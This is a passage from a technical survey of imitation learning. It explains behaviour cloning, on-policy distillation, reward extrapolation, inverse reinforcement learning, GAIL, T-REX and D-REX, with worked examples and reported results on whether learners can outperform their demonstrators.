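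Simchowitz and colleagues built a version of the stable system and trained policies on it. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error when it controlled the system rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than every learned policy.

The theorem about simple policies also covers learners that know the reward for every recorded action but cannot practise. Adding rewards to the recordings is therefore not enough. The learner also needs to know how the system behaves off the expert's path, and it can learn this only from data collected there.

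Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert's behaviour steadies the system. More complex policies can also help, because the worst case depends on the policy being simple. A policy with memory, for example, could infer which environment it was in from the direction the deviation moved.

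Rounding the angles to a fixed list of values makes the problem discrete but introduces a rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that this error adds to the error from having finitely many demonstrations, so more demonstrations don't remove it. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can compound exponentially.

Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before the next observation. In the experiments of Simchowitz and colleagues, chunking avoided the exponential growth. But Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that this only partly explains why chunking works. On 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each,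 policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation did at least as well as chunking. One reason is that people react with a delay. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted their actions better than the current one did. In some other tasks, the delay did not account for all of chunking's benefit, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to chunking acting like an ensemble of policies with different delays.

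A robot trained to copy an expert can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the expert's skill. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises developers to check the coverage of the data, the length of the observation history or action chunk, the training choices, and the difference between the demonstrated situations and those the robot meets before they blame supervised learning itself.

### When many answers are right

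Besides the expert's mistakes, a perfect clone has to reproduce her habits of style, which usually don't affect the score. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that these habits alone can make cloning impossible on an easy task. In the paper's extreme example, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner that has seen no data scores 100%. But however many demonstrations the learner gets, there can be so many possible questions that it has seen hardly any of them, and it can't know which answers the expert would prefer on the rest.

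Real maths problems are partly like this, because correct solutions differ in method, wording and punctuation. Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires a limited set of policies that includes the expert's, which here means modelling how particular people write. Joshi and colleagues instead assume a limited set of possible marking schemes, each specifying the correct answers to every question.

Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, as cloning does, can fail badly. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, of which the true marking scheme accepts 11 and a false one accepts 10. Only one answer is accepted by both, and the expert always gives it. The learner must pick one of the schemes and choose evenly among the answers it accepts. The false scheme gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/10 and the true one gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood picks the false scheme, and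 the learner is right 10% of the time. This failure depends on an artificial restriction, because a real network would simply repeat the expert's answer to a question it had seen. It would still face the problem of what to do on new questions.

Joshi and colleagues' method starts by giving every marking scheme a weight of 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer accepted by the schemes with the most total weight, and then sees the expert's answer. It discards every scheme that would reject the expert's answer and doubles the weight of every remaining scheme that would reject the learner's answer.

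If the expert is always right, this learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of schemes. For a million schemes, that is at most 19 mistakes. The learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it, so it discards at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above its starting value of N. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, so after M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed N.

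The learner needs no task reward, since it never finds out whether its own answers were right. It can imitate the expert poorly and still answer as well as she does. But if the expert makes mistakes, Joshi and colleagues guarantee only that the learner's score will be close to hers. The method is also currently impractical because it must keep a weight for every scheme, and the number of schemes grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them.

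### What data, questions and reward can each fix

The remedies differ in which causes of a low score they can remove:

| What holds the learner back | More demonstrations | Expert's answers in the learner's situations | Practice with a task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations missing from the recordings | Yes, but sometimes slowly | Yes, if mistakes are recoverable | Yes, if practice brings some success |
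| Small errors that grow in continuous control | If the data spread widely enough | Often | Often |
| The expert's random slips | Impractical for some long tasks | Yes | Yes |
| A network that cannot represent the expert | No | Partly, by learning corrections | Partly, by finding another way to do the task |
| The expert's consistent mistakes | No | No | Yes, if the learner tries something better |

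Only the last row requires information that the expert cannot supply. In the other rows, a learner trained on reward gains much of its advantage from practice, because it observes what happens in the situations its own actions lead to. An imitator can gain the same advantage by using DAgger or by practising with a reward inferred from the demonstrations.

When a learner trained on reward outscores a clone, it is easy to give reward too much credit. Suppose an expert driver scores 80 out of 100, her clone scores 75, and a learner trained on reward scores 79. More demonstrations or a few rounds of DAgger might have improved the clone as much. A score of 95 would be better evidence for reward, but only if most of the expert's 20 lost points come from mistakes she makes every time. If they come from random slips, an imitator might have avoided those too.

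## The expert's log-probability as a reward

An imitator can practise without a task reward if some other number scores its attempts. The simplest candidate is the logarithm of the probability that the expert would have taken the agent's action:

r(s, a) = log π_E(a|s)

Here π_E is the expert's policy. The agent acts, receives this log-probability as its reward instead of points or a verifier's verdict, and improves by the policy gradient. Whether it can outscore the expert depends largely on whether the objective includes a bonus for randomness.

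### With and without an entropy bonus

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is. In a given situation it is the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices, so it is 0 for a policy that always does the same thing and 0.69 for one that tosses a fair coin. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add entropy to the reward to keep the agent exploring. If the entropy has a weight of one, the agent maximises

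average of [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)] = −KL(π‖π_E)

where the average runs over the agent's own actions. This is the reverse KL divergence with its sign flipped, so the best possible agent is an exact copy of the expert, mistakes included.

The same holds for tasks with many steps. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the actor's choices and the world's responses. The world responds the same way whoever is acting, so its part cancels when we divide the expert's probability for a run by the agent's. Averaged over the agent's runs, the sum of the log-ratios at each step is therefore minus the KL divergence between the agent's runs and the expert's, and the optimum is again the expert.

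Without the bonus, the agent gains nothing from variety, and in a one-step task it always takes the expert's most likely action. Suppose the expert chooses A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so the agent settles on A. How well that works depends on the true values of the actions, which the reward does not contain:

| True values of A, B, C | Expert's average | Agent that always picks A |
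|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the agent beats its expert on the task reward without ever receiving it. B and C are the expert's mistakes, and the agent no longer makes them, much as a clone sampled at low temperature favors the expert's most common action. In the second case, the expert's most common action is worse than her second choice, and the agent always takes the worse action.

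Smaller bonuses give results in between. If the entropy has weight w, the best policy is proportional to π_E^(1/w), which is the formula for sampling from a clone at temperature w. With w = 0.5, the agent picks A 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%, and scores 0.80 in the first case and just under 0.57 in the second. So for a single decision, a good clone with a temperature setting can achieve everything this reward does. An action that the expert never takes has a reward of minus infinity, however good it is.

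### Predictable situations and early endings

Over many steps, the reward without a bonus has two faults. One is that the agent heads for situations where the expert is predictable. For example, a driver might go through town on 90% of her trips and take the motorway on the other 10%. In town she makes ten choices, each between two streets she uses equally often. On the motorway she also makes ten choices, and each time she stays in her lane with probability 0.99.

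| Route | Reward for choosing it | Reward for the next ten choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | −0.11 | 10 × −0.69 | −7.0 |
| Motorway | −2.30 | 10 × −0.01 | −2.4 |

The expert drives through town nine times in ten and takes the motorway otherwise, but the agent takes the motorway every time. The total reward is highest for the single most likely run, and her trips through town are split evenly among 1,024 versions, each much less likely than the motorway trip. If she avoids the motorway for a good reason, the agent will do worse than she does.

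The other fault is that the reward encourages the agent to stop early. A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and each step lowers the agent's total reward unless the expert is certain to take the same action. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the expert's usual action has a probability of 0.8 at each of them. Finishing the task earns 20 × −0.22, or about −4.5. If the expert gives up at the first step on 2% of her attempts, giving up there earns −3.9, so the agent learns to give up.

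In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analysed this bias in a related family of rewards, which come from a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. Rewards that are always negative encourage the agent to end the attempt, while rewards that are always positive encourage it to prolong the attempt. In their example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With positive rewards, an agent can earn more than the expert by going back from the second state to the first, because it then collects the reward for the first move twice.

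Such a bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that where the task penalizes every step, the negative version can do well without any expert recordings. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for this with two versions of a three-state task, one in which every reward is +1 and one in which every reward is −1. An algorithm biased toward ending episodes does well on the second and badly on the first. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses the bias by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming that it is zero.

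An entropy bonus of weight one removes the incentive to seek out predictable places or to stop, because a perfect copy of the expert then averages exactly zero reward at every step, whether in town or on the motorway. However, the bonus also makes it impossible for the agent to outscore the expert.

### Human experts do not supply probabilities

A recording of a human driver shows what she did, but not how likely she was to do it. To use her log-probability as a reward, a developer first has to estimate her policy, π_E, usually by behavioural cloning. Errors in this estimate become errors in the reward. They are likely to be worst in situations missing from the recordings, where an agent in training most needs guidance.

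Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, reduce this problem by comparing the clone with a "prior" policy p that spreads its probability evenly over all actions:

r(s, a) = α [log π_clone(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

The constant α sets the scale of the reward. In situations that the recordings cover, the reward is positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. In other situations, the clone should revert to the prior, which makes the reward zero, so an agent that has strayed gains reward by returning to where the expert went. But ordinary networks tend to output extreme actions outside the data, such as turning the steering wheel as far as it goes, and Watson and colleagues had to design a special final layer to prevent this.

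Watson and colleagues derive the formula by working backwards from an optimal policy to the reward it maximises. If an agent maximises a task reward minus α times its KL divergence from the prior p, then under its best policy π, α log(π/p) equals the action's long-run advantage over the other actions available. They substitute the clone for π to obtain a reward, and show that it differs from the true reward only by terms that leave the best policy unchanged. However, this assumes that the expert was already acting optimally for the true reward, apart from the randomness that the KL penalty produces. If the expert has a bad habit, the inferred reward will favour it.

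In a small simulated task with several goals, Watson and colleagues found that the expert scored 0.266, the clone 0.200 and the agent that practised on the clone's reward 0.257. In another task with a forbidden state, they added a random "wind" after training. The expert then scored 0.052, the clone 0.002 and the practised agent 0.044. Practice recovered most of the score lost by cloning in both tasks, but the agent did not outscore the expert in any of the four settings they tested.

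The sign of the reward caused trouble again when Watson and colleagues moved to robot tasks with human demonstrations, such as picking up a can. The rewards were mostly positive, which suits a robot that has to stay upright better than one that has to finish a job. The researchers fixed this by subtracting an upper bound to make every reward negative. This was sensible, but it required someone to know that the robot should finish quickly, which the algorithm had not learned from the demonstrations alone.

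Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied an improved version of the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. They kept pi-0.5 unchanged and averaged its actions with those of a small policy that learned through practice. The combination matched or beat pi-0.5 on all six simulated tasks, and on five it succeeded at least 90% of the time, ahead of reinforcement learning with a sparse task reward. A real robot needed less than half an hour of practice. This is good evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations can guide practice better than a sparse task reward. However, the learner also got some information about the task from outside the demonstrations, because the simulator ended each attempt when it detected success.

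### When the expert is another model

If the expert is a language model, a developer can read its probabilities directly and does not need to clone it first. On-policy distillation exploits this. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each token:

score = log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

The first term is the expert log-probability reward, and the second acts as an entropy bonus with weight one. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47. As in DAgger, the student gets feedback on situations it reached itself, but the teacher scores the student's token instead of supplying its own.

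*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain the method's appeal. It compares reinforcement learning on wins and losses to playing without a coach, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves.

The post also shows what such grades leave out. A student model gets a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan and treats it as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which answers correctly when asked, gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of thought. It doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer is entirely predictable from the text before it. (Each token gets credit only for its own score. The exact gradient would also count the scores of later tokens, but Thinking Machines found that this didn't help in practice.)

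For its main experiment, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then took it to 70%. By extending the fine-tuning curve, the company estimated that more fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to get there:

| Way of reaching about 70% | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
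|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on two million prompts (estimated) | 340 | 150 |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Compute is given in units of 10^19 arithmetic operations. On-policy distillation takes about nine times less compute if the teacher's answers already exist and about 30 times less if the teacher has to generate them. Both ratios depend on the estimate that two million prompts would be enough.

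The comparison with a task reward comes from the developers of the Qwen3 models, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduces:

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Here an imitation reward beat a task reward in a tenth of the hours. One reason is that the teacher scores every token, while a verifier scores only the whole answer. But the hours in the table don't include the time spent training the teacher, and a student that catches up with a stronger teacher has not exceeded any limit the teacher sets on its performance.

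Thinking Machines calls this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the student's behaviour has high probability under the teacher. This also limits the reward because, as *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out, the score measures how far the student is from the teacher, not whether the teacher is right.

### Continuing past the teacher

In February 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), proposed a small change that lets the student overshoot. They add a reference model, π_ref, usually the student as it was before distillation. On-policy distillation is the same as maximising

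average of log(π_T/π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_T is the teacher and the average is over the student's answers. The log π_ref terms in the two parts cancel, so adding the reference changes nothing yet. But it splits the objective into a reward, which is how much more likely the teacher is than the reference to give an answer, and a penalty for leaving the reference. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ and leave the penalty as it is. The best policy is then proportional to

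π_ref × (π_T/π_ref)^λ

At λ = 0 this is the reference, and at λ = 1 it is the teacher. When λ is above 1, the student moves past the teacher, continuing in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation.

Take the expert with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the teacher, and suppose the reference chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At λ = 2 the formula gives 0.51 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, which become 0.48, 0.42 and 0.09 after rescaling:

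| Policy | A | B | C | Score if the values are 0.5, 0.9, 0 | Score if the values are 0.9, 0.5, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Teacher (λ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| λ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| λ = 3 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When B is the best action, the student outperforms its teacher, and its score approaches 0.9 as λ grows. The plain log-probability reward failed in this case because the teacher still gives A the highest probability. Extrapolation succeeds because it depends on how the probabilities changed from the reference to the teacher, and B's rose. When A is the best action, the teacher is worse than the reference, and extrapolation makes the student worse still.

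The direction from the reference to the teacher can mislead even when the teacher is better. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The reference chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and scores 0.55. The teacher chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and scores 0.69, mainly because it chooses C less often. But B's probability has grown by a half and A's by only a fifth, so a large enough λ makes the student choose B more often than A. The student scores 0.73 at λ = 2 but only 0.68 at λ = 5, which is below the teacher, and its score falls towards 0.5 as λ increases further.

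The direction should be useful when the teacher is the reference model after reinforcement learning. If that training used a KL penalty of weight β and reached its optimum, log(π_T/π_ref) equals the task reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. The extrapolated student is then the policy that the same training would have produced with a weaker penalty of β/λ. It surpasses its teacher by moving further in the direction set by the task reward, though it never receives that reward itself. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) cautions that the equality is only approximate because real training runs are finite and may not reach the optimum.

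Developers don't have an earlier version of a human expert. They could train one model to imitate weak chess players and another to imitate strong ones, then extrapolate from the difference between the two models, but they would have to know who wins to sort the players.

### How far students have passed their teachers

Yang and colleagues trained two teachers from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on programming, then distilled each back into the original model. With λ = 1.25, the student beat the maths teacher by 2.0 points and the programming teacher by 0.9. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the maths teacher by only 0.9 points, so stopping the teacher's training too soon does not seem to fully explain the student's lead. Raising λ to 1.5 could make performance worse. When the teacher was a much larger model, extrapolation raised the students'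 scores by two or three points but left them far below the teacher.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, show more clearly that the change in a teacher's probabilities during training can be a better reward than the probabilities themselves. Their teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had raised from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME. Their 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7%, and ordinary on-policy distillation from the weaker teacher lowered its score to about 50%. When Feng and colleagues instead rewarded the student for tokens that had become more likely during the teacher's training, its score rose to 63.1%. Applied to Qwen3-1.7B, the method added ten points in about four hours on eight GPUs.

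The largest lead by a student over a bigger teacher comes from Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six maths tests, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher. They noticed that much of the difference between a teacher and a student is style. On maths answers, the average gap in log-probability was 3.5 times as large on tokens of wording and formatting as on mathematical tokens. Their method therefore sets the size of each update by how far the student has moved from its own base model, and uses the teacher only to block updates in the wrong direction.

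| Study | Student and teacher | Test | Student at start | Teacher | Plain distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, from its own RL-trained version | Maths | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, from its own RL-trained version | Programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4B, from a 30B model | Maths | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
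| Feng and colleagues | 7B, from a 1.5B model | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 | 63.1 |
| Fang and colleagues | 8B, from a 30B model | Maths | 37.0 | 73.8 | 65.7 | 76.1 |

These students solve a larger share of problems than their demonstrator, so they exceed it by the second of the four yardsticks, though the demonstrator here is a model rather than a person. The gains over a teacher of the same size are small and not very stable. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup and found that λ = 1.25 was the best fixed value for mathematics. On programming, the best fixed value was 1.5, and 1.25 scored 61.7%, below the 62.6% of plain distillation. Their own method adjusts λ for each token, which avoids the search for a good value, but it gained only 0.2 points over the best fixed value in mathematics. In one comparison by Fang and colleagues, with a teacher from another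 model family, extrapolation scored six points below plain distillation.

The improvement that Fang and colleagues report may also involve little new learning. Their student had already been through reasoning training, and they ran it with its long "thinking" mode switched off, so some of the 39-point rise may come from reasoning skills it already had. The teacher was still essential. When Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's veto from a smaller student, that student ended up with answers of 5 to 13 tokens and solved nothing.

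### Which of the teacher's mistakes get through

In a training run of realistic length, a student picks up some of its teacher's mistakes much faster than others. To study this, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teachers to score eight items in a list but to stop after the seventh about 20% of the time. The students almost never made this error on their own. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation with the usual reverse KL, their error rate had risen by less than 0.05 percentage points. With forward KL, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, it rose by 13 to 23 points.

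The difference comes from how often the student tries the error. Under reverse KL, the teacher scores only tokens that the student writes, so the push towards a token is roughly proportional to the student's probability of writing it. Forward KL trains the student on the teacher's choices instead. Li and colleagues calculate that when the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time, the initial push towards the error is about 50 times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. When they strengthened the reverse KL update only at the point of the error, the students learned the error.

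Reverse KL delays such errors but does not reliably block them. In runs five times as long, three of eight Qwen3 students came to make the error as often as the teacher. When a Qwen3 student already made the error in as few as 0.11% of its answers, 42 steps were enough to raise its rate to at least half the teacher's. The same mechanism should also slow the learning of good habits that the student rarely shows, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

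Extrapolation makes the errors that a student does pick up from the teacher more frequent. For a student that began with an error rate of 1.3%, ordinary distillation raised the rate by 20 points, to about the teacher's level. With λ = 1.4 it rose by 48 points, to about 49%. The formula for the optimum predicts a similar rate, about 43%, because the planted error is one of the largest differences between the teacher and the student's starting point, and extrapolation amplifies such differences whether or not they are improvements. In another test, students began with the opposite fault, running past the end of the list instead of stopping early. Distillation cured this but also raised the rate of stopping early, by 9 points ordinarily and by 95 points with λ = 1.4.

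These errors are easy to miss. On the Qwen3 models, the student's most likely answer stayed correct, but its sampled answers were wrong as often as the teacher's. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing distilled models on sampled answers too.

### Checking the teacher with a verifier

None of the scores described so far can distinguish a teacher's insights from its errors, so several groups have reintroduced a task reward. In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026) describe two ways distillation goes wrong without this check. The student may find a correct solution to which the teacher assigns low probability, and distillation then makes the student less likely to produce it. Or the student may write a wrong solution that is also probable under the teacher, in which case distillation does not discourage it.

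Their method has a verifier mark each attempt and compares how likely the teacher and the student find it:

| Verifier's verdict | Teacher finds the attempt more likely than the student does | Teacher finds it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the group's average | Distil | Skip |
| Average or worse | Skip | Distil |

On six tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average score rose from 45.6 to 50.9 with ordinary distillation and to 53.7 with the gate. Its 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 77.4, so the student was still catching up. When the student finds a correct solution that the teacher would not have written, the gate skips the attempt. This protects the solution but does not reinforce it, so the gate does less than it could for a student that might overtake its teacher.

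Other designs give the verifier a larger role. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the verifier also checks the teacher's attempts at each problem, and where the teacher proves unreliable, the student can learn from the verifier alone. *DiffGate* (2026) uses the verifier to select failed attempts for extra guidance, and the teacher then shows which tokens to change. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the fixed λ of reward extrapolation with one that depends on the verifier's results for each group of attempts, so the student goes beyond the teacher only as far as the checked answers support it. All three methods use the teacher's log-probabilities to give more detailed feedback than a verdict on a whole answer, and use the task reward to decide when to trust that feedback.

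## Rewards inferred from demonstrations or reference answers

The expert log-probability reward favours whatever the expert usually does, including her bad habits. A more ambitious approach infers what she was trying to achieve and rewards that instead. If a driver takes a wrong turn on the way to the airport, an agent that has inferred the destination can leave out the wrong turn. Developers of language models can do something similar when they have a person's answer to a question but not the reasoning behind it. They let the model reason for itself and reward reasoning that makes the person's answer more likely.

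### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that the expert's behaviour would maximise. An agent then trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The trouble is that behaviour never points to a single reward. Brown and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can recover the true reward from observation alone, whether or not the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose a person steers a robot around a table to a door in 12 steps, when she could have done it in 8:

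| Candidate reward | Is her route optimal? | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Yes, like every other route | Anything |
| 1 point for each new square on her route | Yes | Takes her 12 steps |
| 20 points for reaching the door, minus 1 per step | No | Takes 8 steps |

She had the third reward in mind, but standard IRL rejects it because her own route scores badly on it. Most IRL methods search for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so the rewards they infer reflect her limits.

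The most widely used version, maximum-entropy IRL, allows for some randomness in the expert. It solves

min over r of { max over π of [return of π under r + entropy of π] − return of the expert under r }

The inner part finds the highest score any policy could get on a candidate reward r, and the outer part picks the reward for which the expert's score is closest to that maximum. If the expert faces a single decision and chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, the solution makes A's reward higher than B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. An agent that maximises this reward plus entropy then also chooses A 80% of the time, so if B is a mistake, the agent will make it as often as the expert did.

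Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved the same for tasks with many steps. If the search can pick any reward, the agent ends up taking each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert. In their proof, an action's reward rises where the agent takes it less often than the expert and falls where the agent takes it more often. The rewards stop changing only when the frequencies match, and only one policy produces a given set of frequencies.

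*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) compares maximum-entropy IRL with cloning restricted to the policies that the candidate rewards would produce. It shows that the two have the same solutions with unlimited data, and even with finite data if the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of a set of policies. IRL can still make better use of a small number of demonstrations when a simple reward explains complicated behaviour, but its best achievable performance is the same as a clone's.

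An exception arises when the developer already knows which features of the task are good. Suppose a driving reward combines speed and safety in unknown proportions, but the developer knows that both are good. An agent that is faster and safer than the human driver earns more reward than she does, whatever the proportions are. Syed and Schapire used this idea in an algorithm guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator, as Brown and colleagues recount. The guarantee depends on the developer's knowledge of which features are good, which doesn't come from the demonstrations.

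### A classifier as the reward

Running IRL literally is expensive, because every change to the candidate reward calls for another round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), updates the reward and the policy together:

1. Let the agent act, and record the situations it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the agent's state–action pairs from the expert's.
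3. Improve the agent by a policy gradient step with the reward −log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the agent.
4. Repeat.

With equal numbers of pairs from each, the best possible classifier sets D to the agent's share of the combined frequency:

| How often the expert produces a pair | How often the agent does | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of steps | 1% of steps | 0.25 | 1.39 |
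| 2% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The agent earns more for doing what it does too rarely. Once the agent matches the expert everywhere, every pair earns 0.69 and the classifier can no longer help it to change. (The reward is always positive, so GAIL also has the bias towards prolonging an attempt that Kostrikov and colleagues described.)

Ho and Ermon show that this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's and the expert's state–action frequencies, which is zero only when the two are equal. An optional entropy bonus, which *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) includes in its statement of the result, makes the agent a little more random than the expert. With or without the bonus, the objective gives the agent no incentive to do the task better than the expert.

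GAIL can get close to the expert's performance with little demonstration data. Ho and Ermon tested it on simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on the true reward. On the larger tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. But cloning needed less data than GAIL on one arm-reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much practice in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

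### Learning a reward from a ranking

To get past the demonstrator, a reward has to explain why some of her attempts were better than others. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, do this with a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations in order from worst to best and trains a network to give every situation a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. For a worse demonstration i and a better one j, with predicted totals R_i and R_j, the loss is

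loss = − log [ exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)) ]

If the network predicts a total reward of 2 for the lower-ranked demonstration and 3 for the higher-ranked one, the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the two totals, the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL, but here it has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, and a reward that matches the ranking has a lower loss.

Suppose a robot walks 10, 20 and 30 metres before falling in three recordings, which are ranked from worst to best in that order. A reward that grows with distance fits this ranking and scores a 100-metre walk higher than any of the recordings. Reinforcement learning can then search for such a walk. However, the ranking does not guarantee that the inferred reward will depend on distance, because something else may have increased along with it, such as how far the robot leans forward.

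In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings per game. The network's input was only the screen, with the score and the number of lives blanked out. They cut most of the recordings into short clips and trained the network on thousands of pairs. In each pair, the clip from the better recording started at the same point in the game as the other clip, or later. This favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

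In the main experiments, the ranking came from the true scores, so T-REX did use the task reward, but only to put the recordings in order. This is very little information, since twelve recordings have about 479 million possible orders and a complete ranking therefore conveys at most 29 bits.

Less exact rankings often worked too. Brown and colleagues showed pairs of videos to online workers, and the majority opinion was correct for between 63% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. In simulated walking tasks, it usually did about as well when a learning agent's recordings were ranked in the order they were produced, on the assumption that later attempts were better.

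### Making the ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum then removed the need for anyone to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, generates worse demonstrations on purpose:

1. Clone the demonstrator from unranked recordings.
2. Let the clone act, but replace a fraction of its actions with random ones. For Atari the fractions were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each.
3. Rank the runs by how little noise they contain.
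4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX, then train an agent on the reward.

The idea is to infer what matters from what changes as the noise increases. Collisions are probably bad if they become more frequent, and the colour of the sky probably doesn't matter if it stays the same.

D-REX assumes that more noise makes a run worse. Brown and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability if the clone is significantly better than random play, and they saw scores fall almost steadily as they added noise. But the assumption could fail in other tasks. For example, a cloned vacuum cleaner that gets stuck in a corner will clean more of the floor if an occasional random move frees it. D-REX would then rank the stuck runs highest and learn a reward for staying in the corner.

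A demonstrator's consistent mistakes can also mislead D-REX even when noise does lower the overall score. Suppose a driver always brakes at green lights. Random actions make her clone brake there less often, but they also make it swerve, so the noisy runs are worse overall. Braking at green lights is then more common in the better runs, and D-REX may learn to reward it. D-REX can use the noise to learn how the demonstrator differs from a random agent, which is useful if she can improve by going further in the same direction, but it can't learn from the noise which of her regular habits are bad.

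Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent is certain to beat the average demonstration, for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > policy error + 2 × reward error / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The reward error is the largest mistake the learned reward makes in any situation. The policy error measures how much the agent's visits to different situations differ from those of the best possible policy. With γ = 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator has to be more than 2 points below the best possible return. The better the demonstrator is, the more accurate the learned reward has to be.

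### Scores against the best demonstration

The two studies used different recordings, so the table gives each agent's average score beside the best recording it learned from:

| Task | Best recording for T-REX | T-REX agent | Best recording for D-REX | D-REX agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
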